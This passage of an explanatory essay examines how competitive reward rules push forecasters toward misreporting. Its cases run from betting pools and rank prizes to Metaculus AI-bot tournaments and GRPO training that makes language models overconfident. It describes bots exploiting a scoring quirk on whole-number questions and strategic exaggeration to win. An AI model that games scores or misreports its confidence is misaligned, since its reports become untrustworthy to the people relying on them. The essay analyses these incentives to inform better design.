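In the first three rows, the risk-neutral agent wants to lower the pool's overall figure from 80% to 71%, and its report must be more extreme as its share of the money shrinks. With ten agents, even a report of 0% isn't enough. The Kelly bettor hedges by moving its report toward its rivals' reports in a small pool, and it reports more honestly as the pool grows. This fits *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule*, which finds that this kind of payment is not strictly proper but that near-honest reporting is an equilibrium under realistic conditions.

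Using proper scores inside the pool doesn't solve the problem. Lambert and colleagues also consider dividing the money in proportion to each agent's stake times its proper score. They acknowledge that honesty is not optimal under this rule, but suggest that it nearly is in large groups, where one agent barely affects the total. But the total also depends on the outcome, however many agents there are. If the agents in a large field report 80%, their average Brier score is 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so a point earned in the second case is worth almost three times as much. An agent that believes 60% should therefore report 36%, and even one that agrees with the field should report 60%.

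Witkowski and colleagues make the same objection to dividing by total scores. In their example, an agent believes an event has a 50% chance of happening, and its only rival reports 100%. The agent expects 71% of the prize if it reports honestly and 74% if it reports 80%.

A developer could restore the incentive to report honestly in a large pool by rewarding each agent with the logarithm of its payout, which turns the reward back into a difference between log scores. The rewards would no longer add up to a fixed amount, which is awkward when dividing real money but may not matter if the reward is only a number used in training.

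### What an entry cost adds

Even Kelly bettors stop revealing their beliefs when the operator takes a cut. Suppose the favorite has 64.3% of the money, as in the earlier two-horse race. Without a take, a small Kelly bettor who gives the favorite an 80% chance puts 80% of their money on it and 20% on the longshot. With a 10% take, the formula in *Single-Event Multinomial Full Kelly via Implicit State Positions* (Long, 2026) gives 30% on the favorite and the rest in cash. A bettor who gives the favorite a 70% chance doesn't bet at all. Kelly noted that in races with more than two horses, the bettor might even back a horse on which they expect to lose money, as insurance for their other bets.

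An entry fee, or just the computing needed to make a forecast, should likewise keep AI agents that nearly agree with the other agents out of a reward scheme. This is an inference from models of betting pools, and nobody has shown it with AI agents.

Suppose a developer publishes a baseline forecast of 71% and pays each agent the difference between its Brier score and the baseline's, minus a fee of 0.01. Before the fee, an agent expects to earn the square of the distance between its belief and the baseline, so it enters only if it disagrees by more than 10 percentage points. If eight agents believe 65% and two believe 95%, the average belief is 71%, but only the two that believe 95% will enter. The developer will see an average forecast of 95%, although every agent that took part reported honestly.

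Such costs may be useful because, as Lambert and colleagues point out, requiring a deposit discourages people who know less than the others, while a generous subsidy attracts them. If the two agents at 95% have evidence that the other eight lack, the fee has kept out less informed agents. If the two are just overconfident, it has removed the agents that could have corrected them. The developer can't tell which from the reports alone, but could treat silence as rough agreement with the baseline. Counting the eight missing agents at 71% would bring the average down to about 76%.

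## Theory of prizes for finishing first

When only first place earns a prize, the margin of victory or defeat doesn't affect what a contestant receives. Contestants therefore care about their chance of finishing first, which depends on how much their scores vary as well as on their average score.

Suppose a contestant expects to finish 10 points behind its only rival, and the final gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. It wins 16% of the time. If it takes risks that double the standard deviation, it wins 31% of the time, and still 27% if those risks also lower its average score by 2 points. The rival benefits from a smaller standard deviation. Its chance of winning would rise from 84% to 95% if it could halve the standard deviation, even if doing so lowered its average score by 2 points.

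In a large field almost every contestant is behind, because each has to beat the best of the others. Ten equally good contestants each win 10% of the time. If one doubles the standard deviation of its score, it wins about 24% of the time.

*Gambling in risk-taking contests* (Embrey, Seel and Reiss, 2024) points out that a contest for a single prize has only two results, so cautious and reckless contestants should both want the highest chance of winning.

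### Gambling and effort

In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) modeled a contest in which people choose how hard to work and how much risk to take. In the only equilibrium, they take too much risk and put in little effort. The more the result depends on luck, the less extra work changes anyone's chance of winning. Giving the top prize to the most moderate result instead of the highest can restore effort and discourage risk.

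*Gambling in contests* (Seel and Strack, 2013) models a contest without effort. Each contestant privately watches a value that moves up and down at random and decides when to stop. Anyone whose value reaches zero has to stop, and the highest final value wins.

Suppose each contestant's value starts at 15, and each step has a 48% chance of raising it by one and a 52% chance of lowering it by one. If both contestants stop immediately, they keep their 15 and each wins half the time. If one of them instead continues until its value reaches 16 or zero, it reaches 16, and wins, 89% of the time. Its final value averages only 14.3, but the loss doesn't matter to a contestant who cares only about winning. Seel and Strack found that expected losses are largest when the gamble is moderately unfavorable, because slightly unfavorable gambles lose little on average and contestants mostly avoid very unfavorable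 ones.

When Embrey and colleagues tested this model in a laboratory, people took risks much as it predicted. But they behaved similarly when their pay didn't depend on a rival, so the contest was not the only cause. Embrey and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nieken and Sliwka in which contestants who were behind tended to take more risk.

Effort need not collapse if losses are limited. In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2022) let contestants add any fair gamble to their output as long as the result can't fall below zero. In equilibrium, a contestant's chance of winning rises in proportion to its output, so contestants still have a reason to work. The gambles are large. With ten contestants, each one's output after gambling is less than a tenth of its average about 60% of the time, but can reach ten times the average. In large enough contests, contestants work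 harder than they would without gambling.

### Why forecasters exaggerate

A forecaster can gamble by reporting a more extreme probability than they believe. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that when two forecasters each care about doing better than the other as well as about a proper score, they should typically exaggerate toward 0% or 100%.

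Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which two forecasters predict one event. One believes it has an 80% chance of happening, and the other believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, so it expects a 20% chance of winning. If it reports 91% instead, it wins whenever the event happens, so it expects an 80% chance. The exaggeration worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.012, so a bonus for winning of just over 0.02 on the same scale would be enough to tempt it. The second forecaster has the same reason to report an even higher probability.

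*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens when contestants anticipate each other's reports. In one example, an event has either a 30% or a 70% chance of happening, and both are equally likely beforehand. One forecaster knows which chance is the true one, while the other doesn't and so believes 50%. The forecaster whose report is closer to the outcome wins, and a coin toss settles ties.

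If the true chance is 30%, then in equilibrium the informed forecaster reports 0%, and the uninformed one reports either 0% or 100% at random. Half the time they both report 0%, and each has an even chance of winning. The rest of the time they report opposite extremes, and the informed forecaster wins 70% of the time. Overall, the informed forecaster wins 60% of the time.

Neither forecaster would gain by reporting honestly. The informed forecaster would win only 50% of the time with an honest report of 30%, because a rival at 0% would beat it whenever the event didn't happen. An uninformed forecaster who honestly reported 50% against a rival at 0% would win only 30% of the time. If both were honest, the informed forecaster would win 70% of the time, so dishonest reporting also makes the contest worse at picking the better forecaster.

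More rivals make this problem worse. With nine uninformed rivals who each pick an extreme at random, the informed forecaster wins about 14% of the time. It wins almost only when the event does not happen, and even then it usually shares first place with about half the field.

With two events and a prize for the best total score, the informed forecaster may report probabilities above or below the true ones. If each event has a 40% chance, its equilibrium strategy is to report 50% on both events 37.5% of the time, and otherwise to report 0% on one and 50% on the other.

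When forecasters predict a number instead of a probability, a small shift can win more often than an extreme one. Witkowski and colleagues consider three forecasters predicting a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three say 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one says 0.49 while the others stay at 0.5, that forecaster is closest almost half the time, but saying 0 would make them closest only a quarter of the time.

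### Why a clear leader hedges

Monroe and colleagues prove that a long contest does not solve the problem when one forecaster is much better than the rest, even though luck averages out over many events and the best forecaster might be expected to win honestly.

In their model, one forecaster knows the chance of every event and the others know nothing. Suppose each event has either a 10% or a 90% chance. We can reword the 90% events, so that "it rains" becomes "it stays dry," and then every event has a 10% chance. If everyone is honest, the informed forecaster reports 10% on every event and its rivals report 50%. The informed forecaster would do better to report 30%, halfway between the truth and its rivals' reports.

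The proof treats a forecaster's reports as a point, with one coordinate for each event, and the outcomes as a corner of a cube, where each coordinate is 0 or 1. Under the Brier score, the forecaster whose point is closest to that corner wins. A rival who reports 50% on everything is at the center of the cube, equally far from every corner. Compared with the center, the leader's reports of 10% are much closer to the corners where few events happen and farther from those where many do. If the leader moves toward the center, it still wins at the first set of corners, though by less, and also wins at some corners where it would have lost.

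A forecaster who reports the same number below 50% on every event beats a rival who reports 50% if the share of events that happen is less than halfway between the two numbers. A report of 10% wins if fewer than 30% of the events happen, and a report of 30% wins if fewer than 40% do. With 20 events, reporting 30% instead of 10% raises the leader's chance of winning from 99.3% to 99.98%. A report of 49% would be even safer if the rival were certain to report exactly 50%, but 30% still works if the rival strays a little from 50%.

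Monroe and colleagues say that their theorem covers an example like this one with 32 or more events, but one of their conditions requires about 2,300 events. The calculation for 20 events doesn't rely on the theorem, so hedging can help in short contests too.

The benefit of misreporting becomes tiny as the contest gets longer. With 100 events, an honest leader would lose less than once in ten million contests, and even a small extra payment for accuracy would make shifting forecasts by 20 percentage points unprofitable. But if the prize is the only reward, the contestant who knows the most has a reason to submit forecasts that are 20 points off. Nobody has worked out the full equilibrium for more than two events, so we don't know exactly how much a leader would shift its forecasts against rivals who also acted strategically.

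### When two contestants stay nearly honest

Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will be nearly honest if the result is sufficiently in doubt. Each must think its chance of winning is roughly between 20% and 80%, be unsure what the other will report, and expect luck to affect the final scores a good deal. A single event then has little effect on the scores compared with all the other events. Over such a small change in score, each extra fraction of a point adds about the same amount to the chance of winning, so the contestant does best by maximizing its expected score.

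These conditions are hard to meet together. The proof requires the gap between the two total Brier scores to have a standard deviation of at least 4. For two forecasters who disagree by 20 percentage points on events with probabilities near 50%, reaching that level takes about 400 events. But over 400 such events, a contestant whose score is better by 0.01 per event would win about 84% of the time, which is too one-sided.

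The result also covers only two contestants. Monroe and colleagues expect good forecasters in a larger group to exaggerate, because each has to beat the best score among the others.

### When the best forecaster loses to luck

Even if everyone is honest, the winner of a large contest may not be one of the best forecasters. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated a contest with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The contestants' typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points, and each forecast was equally likely to be too high or too low. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

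The best forecasters make nearly the same predictions and get nearly the same score. Other forecasters' scores vary more, so some beat the best by luck. Suppose that 100 events each have a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster has a total squared error of exactly 25, where lower is better. A forecaster who randomly says 40% or 60% for each event averages 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so beats the perfect forecaster around 15% of the time. Among hundreds of such forecasters, at least one will almost certainly beat the perfect forecaster.

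The effect was weaker when even the best contestants made moderate errors. It also depends on contestants making independent errors, and Aldous acknowledges that people with the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction. Still, a developer who tested 300 versions of an agent on 100 questions and kept the top scorer could easily end up with a lucky one.

Monroe and colleagues quote Aldous's remark that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'" as an example of the belief they refute. This is a little unfair, because Aldous was writing about expected scores, for which the remark is correct, and he says later in the article that contestants who want only to win should not report truthfully.

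### Drawing the winner at random

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can't make honesty strictly the best policy if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. Such a contest has only a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities. Some dishonest reports must therefore do just as well as the honest one. Their solution is a series of lotteries that favor better forecasts:

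1. After an event, calculate every forecaster's Brier score.
2. Give each of the n forecasters a 1/n chance of winning a point, and adjust it by 1/n times the difference between its score and its rivals' average score.
3. Draw the winner of the point using those chances.
4. Repeat this for every event, and give the prize to whoever has the most points, breaking ties at random.

For the three agents from the first example, who forecast an event with a 70% chance, the chances of winning the point are:

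| | A (50%) | B (70%) | C (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the event happens | 26.7% | 34.7% | 38.7% |
| If it doesn't | 46.7% | 34.7% | 18.7% |
| Average | 32.7% | 34.7% | 32.7% |

B, which had no chance of winning under winner-take-all, is now the most likely winner. The adjustment in step 2 is a scaled-down difference score, so each forecaster maximizes its chance of a point, and therefore of the prize, by reporting honestly. This holds as long as the forecasters treat the events as unrelated. A simpler version, which holds the lottery for one randomly chosen event, works even when the events are related, but it limits each forecaster's chance of the prize to at most 2/n, which is 2% in a field of 100.

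The series of lotteries will eventually pick the best forecaster, but it may take a very long time. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one perfect forecaster and 99 terrible ones who are always certain of the wrong outcome. The perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of winning each point, and each of the others has a chance of just under 1%. After 100 events, the perfect forecaster has two points on average, but there is a better than 80% chance that at least one of the others has four or more.

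Frongillo and colleagues propose choosing the winner by a single random draw at the end, in which each forecaster's chance is proportional to e^(ηS), where S is its total Brier score and η is a small number chosen by the organizer. One event can change S by at most 1, so when η is small, a forecaster's chance of winning rises almost linearly with its score on that event. Two closely matched contestants stay nearly honest for the same reason, but here the organizer adds the uncertainty on purpose. Frongillo and colleagues prove that any report more than 4η away from a forecaster's belief is a mistake, whatever its rivals do. With η = 0.0025, no forecaster has a reason to report a probability more than one percentage point from its belief.

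But with such a small η, a lead also helps very little. A contestant who is 10 points ahead of a rival after 100 events, which is a large margin, would have a chance only 2.5% higher than the rival's, such as 10.25% compared with 10%.

The formulas in Frongillo and colleagues' proofs give the number of events that is enough to guarantee a 95% chance of picking a forecaster whose average Brier score is within 0.1 of the best:

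| Rule | 100 contestants | 10,000 contestants |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins, if everyone were honest | 1,520 | 2,441 |
| One weighted draw | 166,000 | 258,000 |
| A lottery for each event | 444,000 | 68 million |

These are worst-case guarantees, and real contests might need far fewer events. Frongillo and colleagues conclude that strategic behavior carries no penalty, because the number of events needed grows with the size of the field at the same rate in the weighted draw and the ordinary contest. But in the table, the weighted draw needs more than 100 times as many events as the ordinary contest, so an organizer with only a few hundred questions has to choose between honest reports and a good chance of picking the best forecaster.

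### Correcting the reports afterward

An organizer could also keep the ordinary prize and try to undo the exaggeration. Lichtendahl and Winkler note that exaggeration can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, and that a decision maker can adjust for it.

That adjustment works only if the organizer knows in which direction contestants distort their reports. Rank prizes don't distort every report in the same direction, because a contestant's best report depends on its position in the field. A report of 30% could come from a leader who believes 10% and is protecting its lead, or from someone far behind who believes 40% and needs a lucky result. Moving every forecast toward 50% would improve the second report but worsen the first.

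A calibration check could miss the problem too. Suppose events happen 10% of the time when the leader forecasts 30%, and 40% of the time when the trailing contestant forecasts 30%. The forecasts could look well calibrated when combined, so an organizer would have to check leaders and trailing contestants separately. Monroe and colleagues suggest showing less of the leaderboard, so that contestants are less sure whether they are ahead or behind.

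## Evidence from forecasting contests

In 2017 the statistician Andrew Landgraf won a contest in forecasting American college basketball on the machine-learning site Kaggle. He chose his entries for their chance of winning a prize rather than their accuracy. He beat more than 440 competitors, according to *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, published by Battelle, the research organization where he worked.

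Each entrant gave a probability for every possible game among the 68 teams, and Kaggle applied a log score to the games that took place. The top five won prizes. In an interview with Kaggle, Landgraf said that he built one model of the games and another of what his rivals would submit, based on entries from 2015. He used both models to simulate 10,000 leaderboards. He then drew many pairs of entries from the range of probabilities he found plausible, and submitted the pair that finished in the top five most often. He estimated that this pair had a 25% chance of winning a prize, compared with 15% if he had submitted his best estimate for each game.

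Some of that gain may come from entering twice rather than from misreporting, because the 15% is for one entry and the 25% is for two, which can cover different outcomes. Both figures come from Landgraf's own model, although it predicted the fifth-place score well in 2016 and 2017. His win is weak evidence for the method, since a prize was fairly likely either way. For the next year's contest, which had only three prizes, he put his chance of winning one at about 4%.

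In *Predicting the NCAA Basketball Tournament for Fun and Profit*, a set of slides about the 2015 Kaggle contest, Arfa and Femiano (2015) advised others to "gamble more" by changing the predictions for a few games by hand. They reported that most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had done this, but gave no counts. Their own entry came 79th of 341 with an average loss of 0.480 (lower is better), compared with 0.439 for the winner and 0.489 for the median team.

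Teams that gambled could finish near the top or the bottom of the standings. Suppose the median team had rated five of the 63 games as even but put 99% on one side in each. If all five guesses were right, a 1-in-32 chance, its loss would have fallen to about 0.435, enough to win. If four were right and one wrong, its loss would have risen to about 0.508.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a much smaller contest, in which a perfect forecaster faced 30 others on five numerical questions. With honest forecasts, it finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Sempere and Lawsen picked the best of many strategies, each tested in 5,000 simulations, so the difference between one distortion and two could be noise. The gain from distorting a single forecast mostly disappeared after about ten questions. Landgraf expected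 a large gain over many more games, but he had to finish in the top five of hundreds, which takes more luck than finishing in the top three of 31.

Prizes also seem to discourage people from sharing information. Sempere and Lawsen heard from one of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus, who had come to comment less, especially in tournaments with prize money, because "it's better for me not to share." This is one person's account, but it matches what the theory of difference scoring predicts.

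### How Metaculus divides its prizes

Metaculus ranks tournament forecasters by the sum of their Peer scores, the zero-sum difference scores described earlier. A skipped question counts as zero. It then converts these totals into money, using a formula that it changed in March 2024.

The old rule scored each forecast against the median of the others. As Metaculus explains, a forecaster's share of the prize pool was proportional to the exponential of their total score, multiplied by the fraction of the time they had a forecast in place. The exponential undoes the logarithm in the score, so the rule works much like a betting pool, where a small risk-neutral bettor does best by reporting extreme forecasts.

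Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives Metaculus's other reasons for the change. In some tournaments, one person had won more than 90% of the money, which discouraged those who fell behind early. Users had also found the old system too complicated.

Under the new rule, a forecaster's share is proportional to the square of their total Peer score, and a negative total earns nothing. In Sylvain's example, five forecasters finish with totals of 1,200, 600, 300, −600 and −1,500. From a pool of $1,000, the first three receive $762, $190 and $48. If Metaculus had divided the money in proportion to the totals themselves, those three would have received $571, $286 and $143.

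Metaculus considered that simpler division but found that it gave everyone a very small share. Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* compares several alternatives by applying them to past tournaments. Some use the Baseline score, which is a form of absolute scoring because it measures a forecast against chance instead of against rivals.

| Rule | Best forecaster's share of the pool | Top ten's share | Prize kept by a good forecaster who joins halfway |
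|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 41% | 61% | 39% |
| Square of total Peer score (adopted) | 21% | 73% | 25% |
| Square of total Baseline score | 12% | 59% | 25% |
| Exponential of average Peer score, scaled to 30 questions | 31% | 65% | 3% |

People made these forecasts under the old rule and might have forecast differently under another, so the comparison shows only how each formula would have divided the money.

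Another argument against the Baseline score was that it rewards forecasters for easy questions, which take no skill to answer. If everyone says that the sun will almost certainly rise tomorrow, each of them gains about 100 Baseline points and no Peer points. Five such questions would raise a Baseline total from 1,200 to 1,700 and double its square.

Metaculus tells forecasters to report their honest beliefs, and doing so maximizes their expected total score. But it pays them according to the square of their total, which gives them some reason to gamble. A guaranteed total of 1,000 has a square of 1,000,000, while a total that is equally likely to be 500 or 1,500 has an average square of 1,250,000. Metaculus describes the rule as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions.

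### How much gambling could pay

We can check that description against Metaculus's January to April 2026 tournament for AI bots. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. Metaculus ran some of the bots itself, and the makers of the other 111 competed for $50,000. The winner, GreeneiBot2, scored 5,442 points, an average of 18.9 on each of the 288 questions it answered. The confidence interval for that average implies a standard error of about 546 points for the total.

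The expected square of a total is the square of its mean plus its variance. For GreeneiBot2, the squared mean is about 29.6 million and the variance about 0.3 million, so variance adds only 1%. That percentage would be somewhat higher if luck had raised GreeneiBot2's total above its true expected value. Because the prize pool is fixed, however, a bot's share grows more slowly than its squared total. If rivals' totals stay the same, extra variance lowers the average prize of a forecaster who already has more than a quarter of the pool.

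A bot with no edge over its rivals has an expected total of zero, so its whole expected prize comes from variance. With the same standard error of 546, its expected squared total is about 149,000, counting negative totals as zero. The squared totals of the ten leading bots add up to 199 million. Even if only those ten had determined the size of the prizes, this bot's expected prize would have been only about $40. Doubling its standard error without lowering its average score would have raised that to about $150.

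Exaggerating every forecast is a poor way to get that extra variance. Suppose a bot and all its rivals correctly believe that each of 297 unrelated events has a 70% chance, but the bot reports 80% every time. Its expected score is -837 points, with a standard deviation of 426, and it has about a 2% chance of winning anything.

A bot can gain slightly by exaggerating its disagreements with its rivals. If a bot in GreeneiBot2's position believes an event has an 80% chance and its rivals all say 60%, it should report about 80.3%. A bot that expects to break even on the other questions should report about 84%, but would gain only about five cents by doing so.

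Gambling on related questions adds more variance to a forecaster's total score for the same loss in expected score. If 20 events with a 70% chance either all happen or all fail to happen, reporting 80% on each lowers the expected total by 56 points and adds a standard deviation of 494. The same reports on 20 unrelated events would lower the expected total by the same amount but add a standard deviation of only 110. Metaculus gives less weight to some questions whose outcomes are likely to be related, which reduces the incentive to gamble.

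Luck also matters more in short tournaments. For a bot with GreeneiBot2's average score and the same variation between questions, variance would add about 29% to the expected squared total after ten questions. Metaculus no longer pays prizes below $50, so a bot whose prize would fall just short of that has another reason to gamble.

"Essentially proper" is therefore a fair description of a tournament with hundreds of mostly unrelated questions, at least for entrants who care only about money. Those who want to come first have a stronger reason to take risks. GreeneiBot2 finished only 149 points ahead of the second-placed bot, much less than the standard error of its total, and Metaculus found no clear differences in skill among the top ten.

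### What the bot makers did

After the tournament, Metaculus surveyed the bots' makers. Bots that used code to extremize their forecasts tended to have lower average scores, with a correlation of −0.30 across 41 bots. The p-value was 0.055 before correcting for the 33 features Metaculus tested and 0.365 after, so the pattern could easily be chance. Capping forecasts, which keeps them away from 0% and 100%, had almost no relationship with scores. Winners had to answer the survey to receive their prizes, and 62% of the respondents in the analysis had won one, compared with 28% of all participating bot owners.

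Even a firm correlation would not show why the makers extremized. Combining forecasts based on separate evidence can leave the result too close to 50%, and extremizing can correct this. The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, might move a combined forecast of 70% to 85% for that reason. Many bots also combine several forecasts, but if these come from one model reading the same news, extremizing may just make the bot overconfident, which would lower its average score as a deliberate gamble would. Makers with weak bots may also have been more likely to try extremizing.

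Metaculus published advice from 37 bot makers, several of whom discussed these adjustments. One tried extremizing and hedging but dropped both halfway through the season because they seemed to do more harm than good. Another tried extremizing and removed it. A third came 20th in the fall with a simple bot, then added several features, including extremizing and blending with the crowd's forecast, and fell to about 63rd. But a maker whose bot had adjustable extremizing considered it a good design and reported better results than in the fall.

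None of the 37 makers said they had extremized or hedged to beat rivals or win a larger prize. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because Metaculus had asked them for advice rather than their motives, and they were writing for their competitors.

Some makers did exploit the scoring system in another way. On some questions whose answer had to be a whole number, their bots put all the probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without any better knowledge of the answer. People have to draw their forecasts on a screen and could not easily do the same. Metaculus responded by changing the format of such questions. The trick shows that makers respond to how Metaculus scores them, but not that zero-sum rewards caused the behavior, because it would also work under absolute scoring.

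The prize money goes to the people who build the bots, and the language model inside a bot may not be informed that it is in a contest. In Metaculus's own bots, for example, the standard prompt describes the model as a professional forecaster interviewing for a job and doesn't mention rivals or prizes. These tournaments are therefore mostly evidence about the people who design bots, and provide little evidence about how a model would behave if it were rewarded for beating others.

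Entrants in the Kaggle and Metaculus contests chose their own methods, and none of the contests assigned prize rules at random. The 2024 change at Metaculus does not provide a clean comparison either, because later tournaments had different questions and entrants. To isolate the effect of the prize rule, an organizer could give the same questions to similar bot makers and randomly assign some to be paid for accuracy and others for their squared Peer totals.

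The current prize rule is at least compatible with accurate forecasting. In the spring, Metaculus compared the median forecast of ten leading bots with that of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions, using the mean instead for numerical questions. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, which was not statistically significant. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of only 0.26 points in the summer, also not significant. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. A combined forecast from all 274 summer bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points, but models and research tools have improved since then, so the smaller gap is weak evidence about the prize rule.

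## Evidence from training language models on relative rewards

Forecasting contests mostly show how bot makers respond to prizes. Training experiments provide more direct evidence about the models because the reward changes the model itself, which doesn't happen when a prompt tells agents to compete.

One widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), already scores a model's answers against each other. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024, and *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for training language models to reason.

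### How GRPO scores an answer

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer earns a reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. It needs some way to tell what counts as a high reward, because a score that is excellent on a hard question may be poor on an easy one. GRPO compares answers to the same question:

1. Sample a group of answers to one prompt.
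2. Calculate a reward for each answer.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each answer's reward.
4. Divide each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
5. Make answers with positive results more likely and answers with negative results less likely.

Suppose a model tries a math problem four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the normalized reward is +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one.

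Step 3 is difference scoring, with the answer's own reward included in the average. A related method, RLOO, subtracts only the mean of the other answers' rewards.

The competitors in a GRPO group are copies of one model, not separate agents. No copy accumulates rewards or has a lead to protect. When one answer beats the others, training adjusts the weights that all the copies share, so the winning behavior becomes more common in the group and the next winner has to beat it.

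The reward in step 2 is often absolute. In *FutureWorld* (2026), for example, agents forecast real events, and each forecast earns the negative of its squared error, regardless of the other forecasts. The comparison between answers comes only from GRPO.

### Why dividing leads to overconfidence

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, the reward is the log score, and the model's two sampled forecasts are 0.7 and 0.9.

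| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score of 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Log score of 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| 0.7, after subtracting the mean | −0.13 | +0.55 | +0.08 |
| 0.9, after subtracting the mean | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
| 0.7, after also dividing | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |
| 0.9, after also dividing | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

The correct forecast does better by 0.15 on average, and subtracting the mean preserves that gap. But the standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them, so dividing by it gives +1 to whichever forecast does better and −1 to the other, regardless of the margin. The reward is therefore winner-take-all, and the 0.9 forecast wins 70% of the time.

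Larger groups have the same problem once the forecasts are close together. If they are all near 0.7, raising one of them by a small amount d gains about 1.43d if the event happens and loses about 3.33d if it doesn't. These balance at a 70% chance, since 0.7 × 1.43 and 0.3 × 3.33 are both 1. But the group's scores are more spread out when the event doesn't happen, by the same ratio of 3.33 to 1.43. Dividing by the spread makes the gain and the loss equal, so a higher forecast raises the average reward whenever the event's chance is above 50%. This is still true when the forecasts have reached 80% or 95%, so they should keep rising. The same calculation works for the Brier score.

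*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) explains the effect similarly. The paper also finds that the division does little harm early in training, while the forecasts are still spread over the whole range. The distortion appears as the forecasts bunch together, then grows with the model's overconfidence.

### Testing GRPO with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec tested this on an artificial task and a biological one, using the log score as the reward in both. The artificial task had 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own random chance of a yes. A minimal model learned to pick a probability from 1% to 99% for each category.

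The biological task trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on results from a large gene experiment. The model estimated the probability that suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a certain pattern of activity in other genes. The test used suppressed genes that were not in the training data.

They compared GRPO with and without the division, RLOO, and PPO, an older method that compares each answer's reward with a predicted reward instead of with the rewards of other answers. To measure calibration error, they sorted the forecasts into ten bins and averaged the gap between the forecasts in each bin and how often the correct answer was yes.

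| Method | Calibration error, artificial task | Accuracy | Calibration error, gene task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

On the artificial task, the GRPO model ended up forecasting 99% for every category with a true chance above 50% and 1% for every other category. If the true chances are spread evenly, the categories above 50% average 75%, so a forecast of 99% is off by 24 points on average, which is almost exactly the measured error.

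Accuracy, which depends only on whether a forecast is on the right side of 50%, was nearly the same for all four methods, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the overconfidence. The two versions of GRPO differ only in the division, so comparing them gives good evidence that the division causes the overconfidence. But the gene result may overstate how much this would affect a careful developer. For a consistent comparison, Bereket and Leskovec tested the GRPO model at the same late stage as the others, although its validation score had begun to fall much earlier.

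*AlphaBet* (2026) found the same pattern in event forecasting with GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model. The division gradually worsened both the Brier score and the log score, regardless of which one was the reward, but accuracy stayed about the same. The forecasts became too extreme, while the model's ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones changed much less.

Some developers had already dropped the division. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) warned that the division dampens the rare large penalties that discourage overconfidence. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), removing the division when training a Llama model improved a measure of how faithfully the model expressed its uncertainty by 0.06 on average.

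Dividing by the standard deviation may help when answers are simply right or wrong. Ge proves that, under certain conditions, it makes training converge faster. It improved results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but made no clear difference for one with 7 billion. Bay and Yearick (2026) describe two alternatives in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Dr. GRPO omits the division, while DAPO discards groups whose standard deviation is zero because every answer earned the same reward.

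### Training on an absolute proper score

An absolute reward can also make a model overconfident. The usual reward for math and factual questions is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and stated confidence doesn't matter. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared this reward with one that also includes a proper score. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q that the answer is correct, and earns

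c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.

If an answer has a chance p of being correct, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting a confidence of p, which gives an expected reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. The Brier term alone would not ensure this, because a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would get a perfect score, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being correct would lose 0.24 on average. Replacing the Brier term with the log score would cause a similar problem, because an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would get −0.19 on average and a deliberately wrong one would get zero.

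Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 factual questions that require combining information from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They also trained it on 15,000 math problems.

| Test | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
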